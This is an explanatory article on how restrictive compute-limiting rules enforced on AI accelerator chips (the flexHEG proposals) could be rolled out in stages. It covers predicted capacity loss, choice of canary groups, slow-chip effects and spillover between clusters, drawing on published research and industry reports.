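# Staged rollout of an AI chip rule that is meant to reduce computing capacity

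## Chips that accept new rules, and how updates are normally tested on a few machines first

In a staged rollout, engineers release a change to a small group of machines first, watch the results, and then either extend the release or withdraw it. Companies that run large computer services routinely test software updates this way. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would have AI chips accept governance rules as updates. These rules are signed instructions, enforced on the chip, about which computations it may run and how fast. Some of them would reduce the amount of computing a chip can do, which engineers ordinarily read as a sign that an update has gone wrong. There is no published protocol for releasing a restrictive rule in stages, so anyone who tried it today would have to combine software practice with the chip proposals and fill the gaps by inference.

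### A chip with a second processor beside it

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in AI data centres. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) regard accelerators as the natural place to check what AI developers do, because training a leading model takes very large numbers of them and the supply chain is highly concentrated. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the paper as part of a three-part series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, a design that David Dalrymple first conceived.

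*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that adds a guarantee processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to an accelerator. The guarantee processor is a small auxiliary processor that sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing in and out. The enclosure surrounds both the accelerator and the guarantee processor. If someone breaks into it, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys inside and can also permanently disable the accelerator.

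The guarantee processor can issue signed statements about past work, for instance that a developer trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations. It can also enforce a ruleset and block any job that would break it. Petrie and colleagues treat enforcement as optional, but a restrictive rule depends on it. The rule must also refer to something measurable on the chip, such as the number of operations, the size of the cluster or the data used. A guarantee processor cannot detect whether someone searching a program for weaknesses intends to repair or exploit them.

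A cap on the operations that go into one model shows how enforcement would work. In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne sketch, each chip restarts with its memory cleared and its counter at zero, and the guarantee processor tallies the chip's operations. Whenever the chip sends data to another, it also sends its full log, which has a separate entry for every chip that contributed. The receiving processor merges the two logs and keeps the higher figure for each chip. The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, the first chip would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. Under a cap of 5,000, a bug like that would halt the job with two-fifths of its allowance unused, and the halt would look like ordinary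 enforcement from outside.

Other checks are less exact. A guarantee processor could infer the type of job from power consumption, memory use and traffic between chips, without any change to the developer's code. Petrie and Aarne warn that this classification will produce false positives and false negatives. On a chip that enforces the rule, a false positive limits a job that the rule doesn't cover, and a false negative lets a covered job run without the limit.

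### Signatures, expiry dates and a fallback

New rules would reach the chip as firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a basic arrangement in which the chip accepts an update only if every member of a small set of approvers has signed it, so each approver holds a veto. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states, and the manufacturer would load their public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. The main alternative is a voting system, in which a fixed share of the signatures is enough. Petrie and Aarne add that small changes could need fewer signatures than large ones. For example, replacing the whole system could require a supermajority, while moving one parameter within a preset range could require a smaller majority. If the computing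 limit were such a parameter, approvers could tighten it in steps without negotiating a new ruleset each time.

Signatures alone would not bring a restrictive rule into force, because an owner could decline to install it. The design therefore gives each update a lifetime, which an onboard clock enforces. Aarne and Petrie use three months as their example. For the first versions they suggest about one month, so that approvers can patch bugs quickly, with longer lifetimes once the firmware is stable. If the approvers can't agree on the next update, a majority could extend the current one, which prevents any single approver from blocking renewal for all the chips to force its demands on the others. A longer lifetime lets owners ignore a new rule for longer, up to three months under a three-month renewal, while very frequent renewals burden the people who run the machines.

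If an update expires without a replacement, the chip locks down. In a gentler variant, it falls back to a restrictive baseline ruleset that still guarantees some computing. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the baseline could permit any work on clusters too small to be dangerous, along with specific jobs that authorities have signed as safe, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards. They compare it to a bill of rights. But nobody could force owners to patch a flaw in the baseline, and Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline to be very hard to build into early versions. Early chips would more likely stop altogether, so anyone measuring lost capacity during a rollout would have to exclude machines that stopped only because they missed a renewal.

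Dalrymple wanted policy updates as often as every ten minutes, and a three-month lifetime is roughly 13,000 times as long. The original vision was more ambitious in other ways too. Chips would apply an internationally agreed ruleset without reporting to any authority, and the ruleset would restrict what future rulesets could contain. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that key parts of this were probably infeasible at first. Many safety properties are hard to define precisely enough for a chip to check, and nobody could justify trusting a mechanism that much before it had been widely used.

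Two features of the design complicate staged release. The first is rollback protection, which makes the chip refuse any firmware older than the version it has already accepted. Aarne and Petrie generally assume this protection, since without it an owner could prove that the new rules were installed and then quietly return to the old ones. To withdraw a faulty rule, approvers would therefore have to sign a new update with the old contents, whereas a software company would restore the previous version.

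The second difficulty is that a staged rollout needs two versions in force at once, the new rule on the first machines and the old one everywhere else. Aarne and Petrie see this as an opportunity to cheat, because an approver might secretly extend the old version for its own data centres, or a state might delay installation until others had bound themselves. They suggest a technical block on conflicting signatures, but a staged rollout would need an open exception to any such block.

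### What exists in December 2026

FlexHEG is still a proposal, and no accelerator on the market is publicly known to enforce a ruleset signed by several states. Parts of it already existed in April 2025, when Petrie and Aarne cited a prototype that monitored power consumption, chips that run only firmware signed by their manufacturer, and an early Nvidia system for confidential computing that covered a single server. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but estimated that chips with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Firmware changes to existing chips could come sooner, but they would be less secure and would need the manufacturers' help.

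The nearest American legislation, the Chip Security Act, concerns where chips are and sets no limits on what they compute. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Secretary up to one year after enactment to require a mechanism for verifying whether exported chips have been illegally diverted, such as on-site audits or location signals. The quoted provisions also require reports of tampering and allow for stronger mechanisms later, but they contain no procedure for sending chips new rules about computing. An amendment that Huizenga (2026) submitted in June to the House version of the annual defence bill likewise calls for ways to verify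 whether a chip has been "illegally diverted or accessed".

The industry is divided over whether even this narrower task is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates potentially infeasible, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

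The Act's route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. MeriTalk reported that the House approved its version on July 22, while the Senate's remained stalled. By then Senate negotiators planned to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills on China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval the bills needed to join the package, and Bloomberg expected the text within days. One of the companion bills would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

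At the start of December 2026, the Chip Security Act is close to passage but not yet law. It could still matter indirectly for rules on computing, since Petrie and colleagues named US export controls and demand for better model security as the two main forces that could drive development of the hardware flexHEG needs.

### How engineers test an update on a few machines

Software engineers call the small first release a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change and an evaluation that helps decide whether to continue the rollout. The machines that receive the change first are the canary group, and similar machines that have not yet received it are the comparison group, which Google calls the control.

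The chapter gives the example of a web service whose new version has a defect that makes 20% of requests fail. If engineers install it everywhere at once, a fifth of all requests fail until someone finds the bug. If they send only 5% of traffic to the new version, the overall error rate is 20% of 5%, or 1%. This does less damage, but the defect is harder to notice because a 1% error rate may be indistinguishable from normal variation. Google's engineers therefore measure errors separately in the canary group, which gets the new version, and the comparison group. The defect is then obvious, because one request in five fails in the canary group and very few fail in the comparison group.

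Software can act on that difference automatically. If the canary group's error rate is too far from the comparison group's, the release system pauses the deployment and rolls it back, or calls an engineer. Otherwise, the release continues. Someone has to set the threshold in advance, either as a fixed margin or through a statistical test, and balance the risk of stopping good releases against the risk of letting bad ones through.

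Google's engineers consider it risky to test an update by comparing the same machines before and after the change, because time is one of the largest sources of variation. If the update went out on a Monday, the test would compare weekend use with weekday use, and the difference might have nothing to do with the update.

A cautious release passes through a series of groups called rings. The first ring is small because engineers know least about the change at that point, and they watch it for obvious problems such as crashes and failed requests. Later rings are larger and can reveal subtler effects. For systems that process long jobs, Google's engineers advise that a canary, or small trial, should last at least as long as one unit of work. A web request takes seconds, but a large AI training run can take weeks or months. A rule with a one-month lifetime might therefore expire before the first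 ring had finished a single job, and updates every ten minutes would leave no time for such a trial.

### When the loss is the purpose

The obvious signal to monitor in a canary test on accelerators is whether jobs stop or run more slowly than before, which is the equivalent of a failed request. A restrictive rule is designed to cause these same effects.

Suppose, using Google's figures, that the approvers release a rule to 5% of the accelerators in a fleet, and that the rule should remove 20% of the capacity of each. If the rule works as intended, the fleet as a whole loses 1% of its capacity, and the canary group falls 20% behind the comparison group. That gap is as wide as the one the defective web service produced, so the release system tries to roll the rule back. If a bug keeps the limit from ever taking effect, the two groups match, so the system approves the release and the rule spreads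 to every ring without restricting anything.

Engineers could set the system to tolerate lost capacity, but it might then miss a fault that removes more capacity than intended. If the rule calls for a 20% loss and the canary group loses 35%, the extra 15 points are a fault, perhaps from a double-counting bug like the one described above. The capacity measurement shows only the total, and engineers already expect a loss. If they judge by capacity alone, they may withdraw a working rule or accept a faulty one.

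## Writing down how much computing the rule should remove

Engineers can tell a working rule from a faulty one only if they know how much capacity the rule should remove. Approvers write down this amount, called the predicted loss, before release, together with a range. No published proposal explains how to calculate it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It divides a chip licensing scheme into a licence that sets how much work a chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip once the licence runs out.

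The specification has four parts: which jobs the rule covers, what triggers the limit, what the chip does next, and how much computing capacity the rule removes. The trigger and the chip's response describe a single chip. To predict the loss across a fleet, approvers also need to know which jobs are covered and how much computing those jobs use. A rule against "dangerously large training runs" specifies none of the four parts. If the rule instead halves the speed of any training job on more than 5,000 chips, only the capacity loss is left unspecified, and engineers can estimate it from job records.

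The choice of meter also affects which jobs the rule applies to. Clock cycles are easy to count and hard to falsify, but they show only how busy a chip is, so a rule on training that relied on them alone would limit every busy chip, including those doing other work. Traffic between chips is a better sign of distributed training.

The table applies the four parts to the main kinds of rule.

| Rule | Jobs in scope | Trigger | What the chip does | Capacity removed |
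|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on total training computation | Training runs | The run's count reaches the cap | Halts the run | All of the run's work beyond the cap |
| Bandwidth limit outside an approved set of chips | Jobs that send data out of the set | Traffic reaches the limit | Holds traffic at the limit | The time chips spend waiting for data |
| Variable slowdown | Jobs that the rule names | A condition such as job size | Runs with slower or scarcer memory | Anything from almost none to most, depending on the work |
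| Expiring licence | All work on the chip | The allowance reaches zero | Stops or drops to a very low speed | All or nearly all of an unlicensed chip's work |

### Caps, bandwidth limits and licences

Petrie and Aarne give the example of a cap that halts a training run after 10²⁶ operations. A developer could save the unfinished model and resume it as a "new" job, so Petrie and Aarne suggest a delay of about three months before the chips accept outside data. Reaching 10²⁷ operations would then take ten restarts and at least 30 months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also allows for a severe slowdown instead of a halt.

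A cap removes no computing until a run reaches it. If 20,000 chips together performed 10¹⁹ operations per second, they would need about 116 days to reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations. An update with a three-month lifetime would expire before then, so the correct prediction could be that it removes nothing. Even when the cap does halt a run, the chips can take other work, so the fleet may lose very little computing although the run loses everything beyond the cap.

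The effect of bandwidth limits is harder to predict. In the version called Fixed Set, approved chips are grouped into pods, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to everything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works through an example with pods of 128 Nvidia H100 chips and Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. During ordinary training, each pod must exchange its gradients, the corrections to those parameters, after every batch of data. That comes to about 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. A pod that only answers users' requests needs about 85 kilobytes per second, because text is compact. A limit between these two rates could block training across pods while leaving the model usable.

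Developers can also train with less communication. Scher and Thiergart assume that developers could compress the data a hundredfold and exchange it a hundredth as often, which would reduce the requirement to 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which would slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold and nearly stop ordinary training too. At a looser limit of 13.1 megabytes per second, ordinary training would still nearly stop, but low-communication training would run at full speed. The amount of computing removed would then depend on which training method developers use, which the rule's text may not mention.

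How much a bandwidth cut slows training also depends on the size of the job. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) simulated training the same model with the bandwidth between servers halved, from 400 to 200 gigabytes per second for each server. The cut made no visible difference on up to 2,048 chips, but on 4,096 chips training took 1.64 times as long, a 39% loss of speed.

Predicting a limit's effect can also expose bad drafting. Scher and Thiergart found that under their own limit, applied without exceptions, loading the model onto a pod would take about 75 days, so they propose allowing occasional fast transfers, such as once every 48 hours. A limit can also fail to specify what it applies to. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions a proposal, originally from a US government request for comment, to keep communication outside the pod below 1 gigabyte per second. A limit on each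 chip would still let a pod of 128 chips send almost 128 gigabytes per second, nearly enough for ordinary training, while a limit on the whole pod would slow training more than a hundredfold.

An expiring licence has the simplest action but an awkward scope. The think tank CNAS (2024) proposed that chips should need a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design in which thousands of small circuits on the chip each hold a usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the circuit blocks logic that the chip can't work without. Ansari describes another scheme, in which the chip falls back to 1% of its performance.

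If 2% of a fleet's chip-hours fall on unlicensed chips, the fleet loses 2% of its capacity under Petrie's design and 1.98% with the fallback. Predicting the 2% is harder than calculating the loss from it. The 2% should include only chips that approvers refused to license, not chips that are waiting for a late renewal or have just restarted. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop a chip at once.

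### Slowing a chip by degrees

A variable slowdown could cut a chip's speed by a chosen fraction. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, designed controls that do this while a job is running. They aim to restrain AI systems that behave dangerously, and they leave it to others to decide when to act. The same controls could enforce a rule on large training jobs.

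All four of the mechanisms they selected restrict memory, because a chip's arithmetic units stand idle when data arrive late. Three of them act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the chip's cores share:

- The size control stops new data from entering part of the cache, so the chip has to fetch more from its slower main memory.
- The delay control holds each request to the cache for a set number of clock cycles.
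- The rate control limits how often the cache can reply.

The fourth mechanism reduces how many sections of shared memory, a small working store inside each core, the core can reach at once.

Ma and colleagues tested the controls on a simulated Nvidia A100 chip running the two phases of a language model's work. In prefill, the chip processes a whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer piece by piece. The table shows how much speed each phase lost at the strongest setting tested. It includes a slower clock for the network that moves data around the chip, a control they rejected as too blunt.

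| Control at its strongest setting | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache cut to one-eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 delay increased eightfold | 3% | 80% |
| L2 reply rate cut to one-eighth | 66% | 19% |
| Shared memory access cut to one-eighth | 63% | 17% |
| On-chip network clock cut to one-eighth | 87% | 59% |

A rule that limited chips to an eighth of their cache would therefore remove most of the capacity for one kind of work and almost none for the other. It is safer for the rule to specify the target speed and for engineers to find the setting that produces it for each kind of job. They can't calculate the combined effect of two controls by multiplying their separate effects. Two independent controls that each halve the speed would leave a quarter of it, but most pairs in the simulation overlapped and left more speed than multiplying would predict.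 A few pairs left less, such as a smaller cache combined with slower main memory during prefill.

The memory controls slowed six other programs, from fields such as scientific computing and graphics, far less than they slowed the language model, although one of the six also depended heavily on shared memory. Switching off cores slowed nearly everything. The slowest control took about 80,000 clock cycles to settle, which is 57 microseconds at the simulated chip's speed (the paper's figure of 50 milliseconds appears to be a mistake). Engineers can ignore a delay that short when they predict a weekly loss.

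None of these simulations included training. Scher and Thiergart treat text processing during training as prefill, so a longer cache delay might barely slow a training job. But training also involves calculating gradients and exchanging them between chips. Someone has to measure which setting halves the speed of real training jobs before approvers write "half speed" into a prediction.

### The formula, and a fleet of 100,000 chips

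With the scope and the depth of the limit settled, the prediction is a multiplication:

**Predicted loss = share of chip-hours in scope × depth of the limit**

A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour, and the depth is the fraction of speed that a job in scope loses. Where the depth varies between jobs, engineers multiply each group's share of chip-hours by its depth and add the results. In the *RAPID-LLM* simulation, the bandwidth cut had a depth of zero for 2,048-chip jobs and 39% for 4,096-chip jobs. If each group used 10% of a fleet's chip-hours, the predicted loss would be 3.9%.

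A fleet of 100,000 chips provides 16.8 million chip-hours a week. If training jobs on more than 5,000 chips use 12% of those hours, or about 2 million, the predicted loss from the rule that halves their speed is 12% × 50% = 6%. That is about a million chip-hours a week, equivalent to switching off 6,000 chips.

The share will vary around 12% from week to week because it comes from very few jobs. At 12% of the fleet, no more than two jobs of this size can run at once, for example two on 6,000 chips each. If one finished two days early and nothing in scope replaced it, that week's share would fall by 1.7 percentage points. If past records show the share moving between 10% and 14%, the predicted loss is 5–7%.

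### Estimating the share from past jobs

Engineers can estimate the share of the fleet's computing that is in scope by listing the jobs run in each week of the past several months, multiplying each job's chips by its hours, and dividing the total for jobs in scope by the fleet's total. If two of a week's 5,000 jobs were in scope and used 12% of the chip-hours, counting jobs instead would badly understate the share, at 0.04%.

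Real clusters are similarly lopsided. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster for developing language models where small jobs were the most numerous but large ones took most of the chip time. Jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5% of the chip time, so an estimate based only on completed jobs would have missed most of the computing. Users cancelled jobs partly because developers often don't know in advance how long to train.

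The amount of computing the rule removes depends heavily on the job size at which it starts to apply. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) covers 3,079 training jobs run on one cluster in the first five months of 2024, each on at least 128 chips. These jobs used about half of the cluster's chip-hours for training language models. A rule that halved the speed of all jobs of that size would have removed about a quarter of the cluster's capacity for such training.

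Job records don't always show what a job was or where it began and ended. In *OmniPilot* (2026), researchers searched 500,000 job records and could identify only 903 that resembled vLLM, a program for running language models. The records showed how busy the chips were and how each job ended, but not which model it used. To protect privacy, the researchers chose not to read users' job scripts. On the US supercomputer Perlmutter, queue rules limit jobs to 48 hours, according to *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025), so a longer training run would have to appear as several jobs. That matters little for a rule about job size, but anyone predicting the effect of a cap on total computation would have to combine the jobs that make up each run.

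Other measurements can fill some of the gaps. *LLMPrism* (2025) presents software that uses network traffic to work out which chips belong to the same training job, and its developers tested it on a cluster of 2,880 chips. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, although nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. For the 5,000-chip rule, engineers could simply ask the owner of each job what it was, because so few jobs are that large. Any jobs that remain uncertain should widen the range.

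### Operators will change their jobs

Past records show what operators did when no rule was in force. Operators have good reason to behave differently once the rule takes effect, and the 5–7% range does not account for that.

A 6,000-chip training job at half speed does as much work as 3,000 chips at full speed. If its operator gives up 1,000 chips, the job falls outside the rule and does the work of 5,000. Assuming that speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, accepting the limit is better only for jobs on more than 10,000 chips. The operators of both large jobs in the example would therefore do better to shrink them. The 2,000 chips they released could do other work, so the fleet would lose almost no capacity. The rule would still slow each large job by a sixth.

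Operators could also split a job in two, if the parts can run separately, or postpone it until the rule expires. All of this is lawful unless the rule's text forbids it, so a loss well below 5% doesn't prove that operators broke the rule. It doesn't prove that the rule works either, because a limit that never took effect would also produce a small loss.

The loss can also grow. A job at half speed takes twice as long to finish, so if operators let both large jobs complete their planned work, the jobs will eventually use twice as many chip-hours as before. In a full fleet with a steady supply of such jobs, their share of chip-hours would rise from 12% to 24% and the loss from 6% to 12%. This increase would not appear in the first week of a run that lasts months, so the prediction has to include the weeks it covers.

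Approvers can't forecast all these choices, but they can decide in advance how to allow for them. They could keep the original prediction and also apply the formula to the jobs that ran. If one of the two large jobs shrank to 5,000 chips, the share in scope would fall to 6% and the expected loss to 3%. A measured loss of 3% would then match the rule's expected effect, but a loss of 6% would need another explanation.

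### Why the prediction comes before the release

Almost any result is easy to explain afterward. If the fleet loses 9% of its computing capacity, someone can reclassify a few doubtful jobs until 18% of chip-hours are in scope. If it loses 2%, someone can say that operators must have split their jobs. Either explanation may be true, but a prediction revised to fit the result can't reveal a fault.

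Approvers should therefore specify, along with the 6% and its range, which weeks of records the estimate uses, the method for sorting jobs, the measured depth of the limit, the period the prediction covers and how they will allow for jobs that change. They can make a separate prediction for each stage of the rollout, including zero for a non-binding stage, in which the limit is too high for any job to reach. They must also decide how far outside the range a result can fall before they intervene.

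Approvers who don't want operators to see the prediction early can still prove they made it in time. Petrie and Aarne suggest recording a hash, a short digital fingerprint, on a public blockchain to show that a piece of training data existed by a certain date. Approvers could do the same with the prediction and publish the full document after the test. Anyone could check the document against the fingerprint and detect even a small change.

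## Choosing the first machines and the steps

Once the predicted loss is recorded, approvers must choose a canary group, the machines that receive the rule first. Engineers can test a new version of a web service on any 5% of requests because each request succeeds or fails on its own, but chips that train a model together depend on one another. If the canary group includes only some of the chips in a training job, the limit also slows the job's other chips. If the group is too small, no job in it will reach the limit.

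### One slow chip can hold up thousands

In synchronous training, the usual method for large models, every chip finishes its share of a step and then waits for the others before the next step begins. The job runs at the pace of its slowest chip. Suppose approvers pick 0.1% of a fleet's chips at random and halve their speed. Each chip has a 99.9% chance of escaping the limit, so the chance that a 5,000-chip job contains at least one limited chip is:

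**1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%**

On average, the job would contain five limited chips. Their own slowdown would lose the work of 2.5 chips, but if they also slowed the other 4,995, the job could lose the work of 2,500 chips, a thousand times as much. A canary test might still show no effect, because those 4,995 chips are in the comparison group and slow down just as much as the canary group.

*Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how such delays spread at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. When four chips pass data around a ring, one slow sender delays its neighbour, which delays the next chip, until all four finish late. The delay spreads across a whole cluster in a few hundred milliseconds. In one case, a GPU became defective and every chip in the job stalled almost at once, with no error message on any machine. Engineers needed more than six hours of test training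 on several machines to reproduce the fault. ByteDance's tracing tool now identifies the responsible chips within 20 seconds in 60% of cases, but an operator without such a tool could find it very hard to tell which chips the rule had limited.

### Slow machines in production

ByteDance also has the best data on how much slow chips delay training. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* draws on records of when each operation began and ended in a sample of steps from the 3,079 jobs. Researchers replayed every job in a simulator with the slow operations reset to a typical duration, then compared the finishing times. Slow chips had made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of all the chip-hours.

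Faulty machines explained more than half of the delay in only 1.7% of the slow jobs, and uneven division of work between chips mattered far more. But the few jobs that faulty machines held back took 3.04 times as long as they should have, against an average of 1.28 times. In every job that slowed more than threefold, fewer than 3% of the chips caused the problem. Scattering limited chips across a fleet would deliberately create this rare and severe kind of delay.

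Operators would also remove the limited chips. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Amazon uses to find slow machines in training jobs on thousands of GPUs. One overheated GPU had dropped from 1.93 to 1.38 gigahertz without reporting any error. After Amazon introduced Guard, the average training step fell from 17 seconds to 10, although other improvements may explain part of the drop. Guard compares each machine with its peers in the same job. If a machine slows the job by about 10%, Guard waits for the next checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, before acting. At 20% or more, it restarts the job at once with a replacement. A system like this would quickly remove a lone chip running at half speed, so the canary group would gradually disappear from the jobs that the rule covers.

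On smaller clusters, people do the same by hand. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 224 training sessions over 73 days on a cluster of 63 servers with eight chips each. Three servers accounted for more than half the exclusions from these sessions. Operators often kept a suspect server out by running a small job on it, so approvers who picked machines without large jobs could end up with a canary group of defective ones. Each large session also needed 60 servers, so limiting the chips in four servers would have forced the operators to train slowly or not at all.

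### A group too small to trigger the rule

In the example fleet of 100,000 chips, a 5% canary group would contain 5,000 chips. The rule covers only training jobs on more than 5,000 chips, so no job running entirely within the group could trigger it.

A cap on total computation requires a far larger canary group. If each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 1,000 chips would take about 7.9 years to reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 chips would take about 29 days. To reach the cap within a one-month update lifetime, the canary group would need about 96,000 chips, almost the whole fleet. Even a three-month lifetime would require about 32,000.

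Tests on small groups can also miss faults that appear only at full scale. On the cluster that Lablup describes, tests on two to four servers went well, but on 60 servers a training job took more than eight hours to start instead of a few minutes. Each server's traffic looked normal, but together the servers were sending so many small, scattered requests that they overwhelmed the part of the storage system that keeps track of files. After engineers changed how the job and the storage system handled files, the job started in under eight minutes. A guarantee processor that merges logs from thousands of chips could have a similar weakness.

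### Whole clusters, lower thresholds and test jobs

None of the chip proposals explains how to choose a canary group. Software practice and the arithmetic above suggest three remedies, and each covers a gap that the others leave.

Approvers could apply the rule to whole clusters, so that no job runs partly under the old rule and partly under the new one. Google similarly advises that, for long-running work, the machines that process one unit of work should all come from the same group. When Microsoft tuned a very large data-processing system, jobs ran across both the test machines and the comparison machines, so it could measure the effect of a change on machines but not on individual jobs (*KEA*, 2021). Applying the rule to whole clusters also gives every chip in a job the same limit, so no chip stands out from its peers and a system like Guard is less likely to replace one.

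The drawback is that a fleet contains few clusters. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) proposes a study of software for running AI agents. It treats one cluster over a fixed period as a single unit because requests that share queues and schedulers affect one another. By that reasoning, a 10,000-chip cluster gives approvers one observation per period, no matter how many chips they measure.

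Clusters also differ in what they run. Suppose the example fleet consists of ten clusters of 10,000 chips each, and two of them each run one 6,000-chip training job. If approvers chose a cluster at random, they would have an 80% chance of picking one where the rule had nothing to restrict. They would do better to pick one of the two clusters with a large job and use the other for comparison, although this puts the whole early loss on one operator, which may be unfair.

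The canary group can be smaller if its threshold is lower. With a cap of 10²⁴ operations instead of 10²⁶, 1,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days, the same time that 100,000 chips would need to reach the real cap. This tests whether the chips count correctly, combine their logs and stop when they should, but not whether they can combine logs from 100,000 chips. The lower threshold also restricts jobs that the final rule would allow. Approvers therefore need a separate rule text and a separate predicted loss for the canary group, or each of those restrictions would count as a fault.

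Purpose-built test jobs are the quickest option because engineers know in advance what the rule should do to them. Under the 5,000-chip rule, a job on 5,001 chips should run at half speed, while an otherwise identical job on 5,000 should not slow. An hour of the larger job would use only 0.03% of the example fleet's weekly chip-hours. A cap is harder to test this way, but engineers could start a job from a specially signed log that already shows almost 10²⁶ operations. Google warns that artificial load exercises most of the code but reproduces few of the conditions of real use. Test jobs also can't show how operators will respond to the rule, since nobody has a reason to shrink, split or move them.

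It makes sense to start with the cheapest step, which is running test jobs to find gross errors. The next step is to apply a lowered threshold to a modest group of machines, and the last is to put a whole cluster under the real rule.

### When restricted work moves next door

Even between whole clusters, work can move from restricted machines to unrestricted ones and distort the comparison. This is called spillover. Suppose two clusters each have 10,000 chips and do 9,000 chips' worth of work. Approvers lower the threshold to 1,000 chips in one cluster, which slows a 1,200-chip job there to half speed. That cluster loses 600 chips' worth of work, or 6% of its capacity. The job's operator then runs 400 chips' worth of the lost work on idle machines in the comparison cluster.

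| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted cluster | 9,000 | 8,400 | −600 |
| Comparison cluster | 9,000 | 9,400 | +400 |
| Both together | 18,000 | 17,800 | −200 |

The gap between the clusters is now 1,000 chips' worth of work, so the test shows a 10% loss when the rule removed only 6%. If the predicted range were 5–7%, engineers would look for a fault that doesn't exist. Together, the clusters have lost only 1% of their capacity, but that figure understates the effect of a full rollout, because the displaced work will have nowhere to go once the rule covers every cluster.

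The comparison group can gain even if no work moves. In *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021) studied another deliberate restriction, Netflix's cap on video quality to relieve networks during the COVID-19 pandemic. They used two very similar, congested links to the same internet provider. For five days, they capped 95% of the traffic on one and 5% on the other. The experiment covered about 14 million viewing sessions.

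Within each link, capped sessions had 5% lower throughput than uncapped ones, so an ordinary canary test would have wrongly indicated that the cap made congestion worse. Capped sessions on the mostly capped link had 12% higher throughput than uncapped sessions on the other link, which showed that the cap had raised throughput. The few uncapped sessions on the mostly capped link gained 16%, because they also benefited from the reduced congestion.

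A slowed training job sends less data, so jobs that share its network or storage may speed up. The size of this effect depends on the cluster. ByteDance's training network had enough spare capacity that jobs didn't slow one another, whereas the servers in Lablup's case were all competing for the same storage.

### Finding spillover and limiting it

The simplest check is to compare each cluster's output with its own expected output as well as with the other cluster's. In the example, the comparison cluster was expected to do 9,000 chips' worth of work and did 9,400. Job records can then show whose work arrived and where it came from. Google similarly recommends absolute measures because the canary and comparison groups can change together.

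The rollout provides another check. Spang and colleagues point out that if the groups don't interfere with each other, the measured gap should stay the same as the new version spreads. Suppose each restricted cluster in a fleet of ten loses 600 chips' worth of work, and 400 of it moves to the unrestricted clusters in equal shares. With one cluster restricted, the other nine gain about 44 each and the measured gap is 6.4%. With five restricted, the other five gain 400 each and the gap is 10%. The smaller early error shows the value of a large comparison group. The change in the gap reveals the spillover, and *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) turns this idea into a statistical test that uses data from successive stages of a release.

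Anything else that changes between stages can produce the same pattern. When Spang and colleagues applied a before-and-after analysis to a week in which they had changed nothing, most of their measures showed false effects, probably because weekends differ from weekdays. A simulated switchback test, in which the same network alternates between the old and new versions on randomly chosen days, did better, and its estimates closely matched those from the two links.

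Switchbacks suit chips less well. Because of rollback protection, turning the rule on or off requires a newly signed update each time, and a training run lasting weeks would carry the effects of one period into the next. Operators could also save their large jobs for the unrestricted days, causing spillover between periods rather than between machines.

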